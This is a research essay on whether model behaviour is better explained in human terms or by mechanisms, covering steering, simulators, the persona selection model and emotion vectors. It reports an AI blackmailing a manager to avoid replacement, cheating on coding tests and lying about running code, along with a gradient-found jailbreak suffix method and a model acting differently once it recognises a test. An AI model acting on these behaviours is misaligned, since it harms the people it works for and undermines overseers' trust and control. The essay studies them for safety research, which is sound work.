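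There is better evidence for such displays than for sliders. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The difference-in-averages method scored 0.94, although it was poor at steering. But a language model that rated the passages scored 0.93, so a display based on activations would need to show something that a reader of the text could not easily see.

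Companies with an interest in these tools have made some of the most favourable claims about them. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, called its bridge demonstration a "surgical" change. It later reported mixed results from feature steering and warned that the technique might not yet be reliable for targeted changes. The later report is more convincing because it runs against the company's interest. Goodfire's Auto Steer had disappointing results in an outside comparison.

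Most users cannot try these methods on the models they rely on, because closed models usually let them send and receive text but not access the activations. The public could talk to Golden Gate Claude only because Anthropic applied the steering on its own computers. Nearly all the comparisons above used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. A prompt found by RESGA can be typed into an ordinary chat box, but finding it requires access to a model's activations, and Saini and colleagues leave open whether a prompt found on one model works on another.

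## Should we explain model behaviour in human terms or in mechanisms?

Researchers name many directions inside models after human traits, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and users often say that a chatbot panicked or lied. These explanations are anthropomorphic because they use human terms such as beliefs, wishes and feelings. A mechanistic explanation describes the activations and the parts of the network that produced the text.

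Suppose a model fails a programming test several times and then cheats, and someone explains that it was desperate. This could mean any of three things:

- The network itself was in a state like human desperation.
- The network represented a desperate character, and that representation affected the words it produced for the character.
- The word "desperate" helps to predict the output, whatever happens inside the network.

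Researchers can test the third claim by comparing predictions with outputs, and the second by intervening on activations. The first is much harder to test, because a network that only represented a desperate character might produce the same text and activations. The best evidence so far supports the second claim for some emotions and character traits. Human terms also predict some behaviour well, but they fail in other cases, such as prompts that work but make no sense to a person.

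### Simulators and role play

The distinction between a network and its characters owes much to "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published online in September 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety had debated several designs for a future AI, such as an oracle that would answer questions. Janus argued that GPT fits none of these designs and called it a simulator.

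A simulator applies one rule to many situations, as a weather program uses the same equations to simulate a storm or a calm day. A language model's rule is to continue a text to fit its training documents. The characters in the text are called "simulacra", and two of them can have opposite goals, so a character's goal is not evidence that the network shares it.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, so that people can use ordinary psychological words for the character without applying them to the network. They compare the model to an improvising actor because the model does not settle on one character in advance.

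Their main illustration is a guessing game. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The chatbot normally has not chosen an object. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the person gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, whereas someone who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. A model could avoid this by writing its choice in notes that the user can't see.

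Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar test for false statements. If a model is making something up, its answers should differ widely in meaning when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character but its weights contain a mistake, they should stay much the same. For example, a model trained before the end of 2022 might keep naming France as football world champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer might also give consistent answers to one buyer, but it would tell different lies to buyers who know different things about the car. These are testable predictions in human terms, although the paper reports no experiment.

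The paper is mainly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the distinction between simulator and character applies after further training, which all the main commercial chatbots have had.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, extend the idea to these chatbots with their persona selection model. They claim that a network learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training, they say, then refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, which users mainly interact with.

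To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In a strict version of the idea, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The next table applies the rule to one answer that contains a security flaw, with invented figures.

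| | Competent and helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the example | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Probability of the flaw if nobody asked for it | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Share after an unrequested flaw | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability of the flaw if the user asked for it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share after a requested flaw | 90% | 9% | 1% |

A flaw that nobody requested makes malice 20 times as probable as before, but a requested flaw is no evidence of malice, because every character would probably have provided it. This difference would explain both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

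Other results fit too. A model trained to use outdated names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training text included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

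Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to reward in post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. In one test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. This suggests that the network draws on such stories when it writes as an AI with a secret. The test does not show that the model has a secret goal in normal use, because the researchers supplied the idea of one.

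The internal evidence includes the "toxic persona" feature and the Assistant Axis, described in earlier sections. Features for non-human characters, such as Amazon's Alexa and video game characters, are also often active in ordinary chats, so the Assistant seems to draw on these as well as on human characters.

### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

Most people who write insecure code mean no harm. If only one writer in 10,000 were malicious, instead of one in 100, only about 0.2% of the characters who add an unrequested flaw would be malicious. If training on insecure code had left models well behaved in conversation, a supporter of the persona selection model could have used this low share to explain the result.

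One reply is that many flaws in the training data looked deliberate. Another is that evidence accumulates. In the example, malicious writers are three times as likely as careless ones to produce the flaw, so ten independent examples would raise the malicious share from as little as one in 10,000 to about 98%. But strict use of Bayes' rule then predicts near-certain malice, whereas GPT-4o became only partly misaligned after training on insecure code. The rule may correctly predict the direction of change but not its size. A prediction recorded before an experiment would be more convincing than one that fits a known result.

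The model also leads to practical advice that researchers could test. If a developer wants the Assistant to keep its system prompt confidential, they could train it to deny knowing of any system prompt or to say that it can't reveal the prompt. Both answers protect the text, but the first is false, so Marks and colleagues expect that training the Assistant to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They also worry that if an assistant is trained to say it has no emotions, the network may infer a character that hides them.

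### Warnings against human terms

Describing a model in human terms can mislead people about what they are talking to. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) cites this as an example of anthropomorphism, which it considers a key ethical risk. On the role-play view, "LaMDA is in pain" is acceptable only as shorthand for a statement about the character in the conversation, much as "Hamlet is in pain" is a statement about a character in a play.

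*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction. It rejects human terms for the network, except as metaphor, but accepts them for the characters the network simulates because they can help predict how those characters will behave. ChatGPT blurred this distinction when it introduced itself with the words "As a large language model", which present the speaking character as if it were the network.

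Human terms may also become more appropriate as chatbots change. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a chatbot's professed wish to survive as mere role play, but suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could make it more legitimate to speak of its needs and desires. This is a philosophical argument about which properties matter, so steering experiments alone can't settle it.

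Marks and colleagues call AI assistants "astonishingly human-like", but a sceptic could find the resemblance less surprising because developers train these models on human text and keep the versions that people find useful. The models also differ from people in many ways. They can write a long program without tiring, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Those traits come from how the software works, so a model trained on an alien civilisation's writings would probably share them. Human terms should work best for explaining behaviour that a model learned from human text.

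### Mistakes that people rarely make

Models sometimes state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", even when they can do much harder mathematics. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. If the author doesn't know the right temperature, the mistake reflects the author's limits rather than the character's. Similarly, a network might represent a competent Assistant but be unable to write that character's answers correctly.

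Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, then told the user it was incorrect, and then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network has a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions and failed to combine this tendency with the Assistant's knowledge.

Marks and colleagues also discuss strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests. Zou and colleagues (2023) found such strings by searching for tokens that made the answer more likely to start with words such as "Sure". Conditioning explains why an answer that starts this way is likely to continue by complying, but not why those particular tokens make "Sure" more likely. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit a fault in the network, much as a drug might change a person's behaviour.

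This may be correct, but the persona selection model could explain away almost any non-human behaviour as a fault, so we need to identify the faults in advance. To test the "strawberry" error, one could try a persona such as a careful proofreader and, separately, put spaces between the letters so that the model receives more of them as separate tokens. If only the spaces help, the error probably comes from how the network processes text and has little to do with the character.

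The internal evidence may be biased too. Marks and colleagues warn that representations learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later. Researchers would then mainly find representations that support the persona selection model. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small number could matter a great deal.

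### Could something other than the Assistant be in control?

Even if the Assistant is a character, understanding that character might not be enough to predict the whole system. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and don't choose between them.

In the "shoggoth" view, named after a creature from horror fiction, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. In the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and only its characters have goals. In the "router" view, which falls between these, post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects a character for each situation, and the selection serves a purpose that none of the characters has.

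In their example of a router, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. A developer trains the model to answer well in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics, and Bob would truthfully say that he doesn't know. The user gets the same false impression either way. Researchers might be able to tell these cases apart with a direction associated with lying, which should be active for the dishonest Alice but not for Bob.

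One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decided the model's task. Heads meant answering a probability question, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 such prompts, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave that outcome a probability near 50%.

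The result counts against the idea that post-trained models only predict what a user would write, but it does not show that a hidden agent controls the coin. The network may have preferences like the Assistant's, or some of the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text. Claude's continuations of text without the chat format usually look like a base model's. After "Please write me a poem about cats", for example, Claude Opus 4.6 produced part of a data file. The model showed no consistent goal there, which is some evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

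The answer could change with more training. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go have shown that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to copy. Marks and colleagues report an unmeasured impression that their model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Emotions as representations

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of the second claim. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

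The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. In one prompt, a user felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. The model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

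In a further test, the model played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. In another, it had to write code that could pass the tests only by cheating. The researchers steered the model with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on one coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
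| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it.

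This is good evidence for the second claim. The vectors were computed from stories about fictional people, yet they changed what the Assistant did. The effects also differed between emotions in ways that a general disturbance would not explain. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

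On one coding task, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated with no sign of desperation in its text. A person reading the transcript might not have suspected an emotional cause, so the activations contained useful information missing from the text.

However, the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood, and the model uses similar vectors for the Assistant, the user and invented characters. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters showed or hid their feelings. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. If the Assistant seems sad throughout a conversation, the network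 may be retrieving sadness from the earlier text each time it writes, as seems to happen with personas.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience, so the experiments leave the first claim open. Stanford University's Luo Lab, commenting on the research in *How emotions affect LLMs*, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains. Sofroniew and colleagues all work at Anthropic, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

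### Five observations compared

The table compares what each kind of account would have predicted for five results from earlier sections. These predictions were reconstructed with the results already known, so they may make both accounts look more accurate than they are. The last column lists explanations that people proposed only after seeing the results.

| Observation | Prediction in human terms | Prediction from mechanisms | Result | Explanation made afterwards |
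|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert personas | Experts answer better and toddlers worse | No new facts, since the weights stay the same; no clear prediction for accuracy | Little or no reliable gain; low-knowledge personas often did worse | Post-training already favours careful sources |
| Threats | More effort or more panic, so accuracy changes | Small changes in token scores, which matter when two answers are close | Average accuracy mostly moved by less than three points; single answers changed | A model has no effort to hold back |
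| Nonsense prompts | Confusion, or a request to explain | Any tokens that produce the right activations can work | Searches found unreadable prompts that work | The prompt exploits a fault in how the network plays the Assistant |
| Goblin habit | Unclear: an actor may drop a habit with the role or keep it | Some spread, since every prompt uses the same weights; no prediction of goblins | The habit spread, but remained about 78 times as common with the "Nerdy" prompt | OpenAI rewarded playful answers and reused some of them |
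| Persona drift | Emotional conversations gradually change the character | The position depends on the text, so a new message can change it quickly | Therapy-like conversations moved it; the latest message mattered most | Emotional requests call for characters unlike the Assistant |

Mechanistic explanations were most useful for nonsense prompts. The architecture implies that some such prompts will work, and researchers used gradients to find them, although nobody could have named a successful string without running the search. Human terms were more useful for predicting that a toddler persona would lower accuracy and that therapy-like conversations would move a model away from its usual persona. To predict either effect from activations alone, researchers would first have to find out which directions in activation space the words affect.

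In human terms, a threat could raise accuracy through effort or lower it through panic, so almost any change would fit. A more precise explanation would predict when each happens. In the emotion experiments, steering with the "desperate" vector had large effects on tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and a multiple-choice exam offers little opportunity to cheat. A typed threat might therefore change behaviour more on an impossible coding task than on an exam. However, the steering results don't show that a threat would activate the vector strongly enough to do this.

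The goblin habit is a problem for both accounts, because neither would have predicted which word the model would pick up or how far it would spread without the "Nerdy" prompt.

### Human names for directions

Mechanistic research depends on human terms from the start. To compute a persona vector, a researcher describes a trait such as flattery, and a judge decides which answers show it. To test the vector, someone has to decide what counts as blackmail or cheating. Without such concepts, researchers would have a huge number of directions but would not know which behaviours to measure.

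Causal tests can show that the word chosen to describe a feature is wrong. In Anthropic's steering tests, for example, the feature labelled as opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than the feature labelled as immigration did. Anyone relying on the labels to change those answers would have chosen the less effective feature.

The name "desperate" could also be too specific. The vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may partly represent time pressure. Researchers could test this by computing a vector from stories about cheerful people hurrying to catch a train. If the new vector increased cheating just as much, "urgency" would be a better name. If it had no effect, the case for "desperate" would be stronger.

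A test can also correct a psychological theory about the character. Steering towards "sad" made blackmail less likely, and reducing nervousness made it more likely in this scenario. Both results contradict the expectation that negative emotions make blackmail more likely, which might lead someone to try to make the Assistant safer by reducing its nervousness.

### Prediction, repair and communication

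Human terms are useful for prediction because anyone can apply them without access to a model's internals. If the Assistant consistently refuses harmful requests, we might predict that it will also object to being retrained to accept them. This first guess takes little effort, and an experiment can check it. Mechanisms are more useful when the text reveals little, as when the steered model cheated without sounding desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that strong activation of the "desperate" vector could prompt a closer check of the model's output.

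An account in human terms can suggest how to change the training examples to repair a model's behaviour, as the comparison with a school play does for inoculation. Mechanistic tests can reveal side effects that the human description doesn't suggest. Making a model calmer reduced blackmail and cheating, but steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy, and steering away from them made answers harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence. With strong steering towards "loving", it told the user that they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition".

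Communication needs both precision and ordinary language. Shanahan and colleagues admit that avoiding words such as "knows" and "thinks" often makes prose clumsy. A writer can keep the human word and still make clear which claim it supports:

| Common wording | More precise wording | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model panicked" | "The Assistant's reply expressed panic" | The text |
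| "The model cheated because it was desperate" | "Strengthening a direction associated with desperation made cheating more common" | A steering experiment |
| "The model wants to survive" | "The model wrote as a character that wants to survive" | The text, with the prompt that came before it |

Describing the behaviour more precisely does not make it less serious. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot with email access tricks someone into sending real money, it is little comfort that the chatbot was only playing a role.
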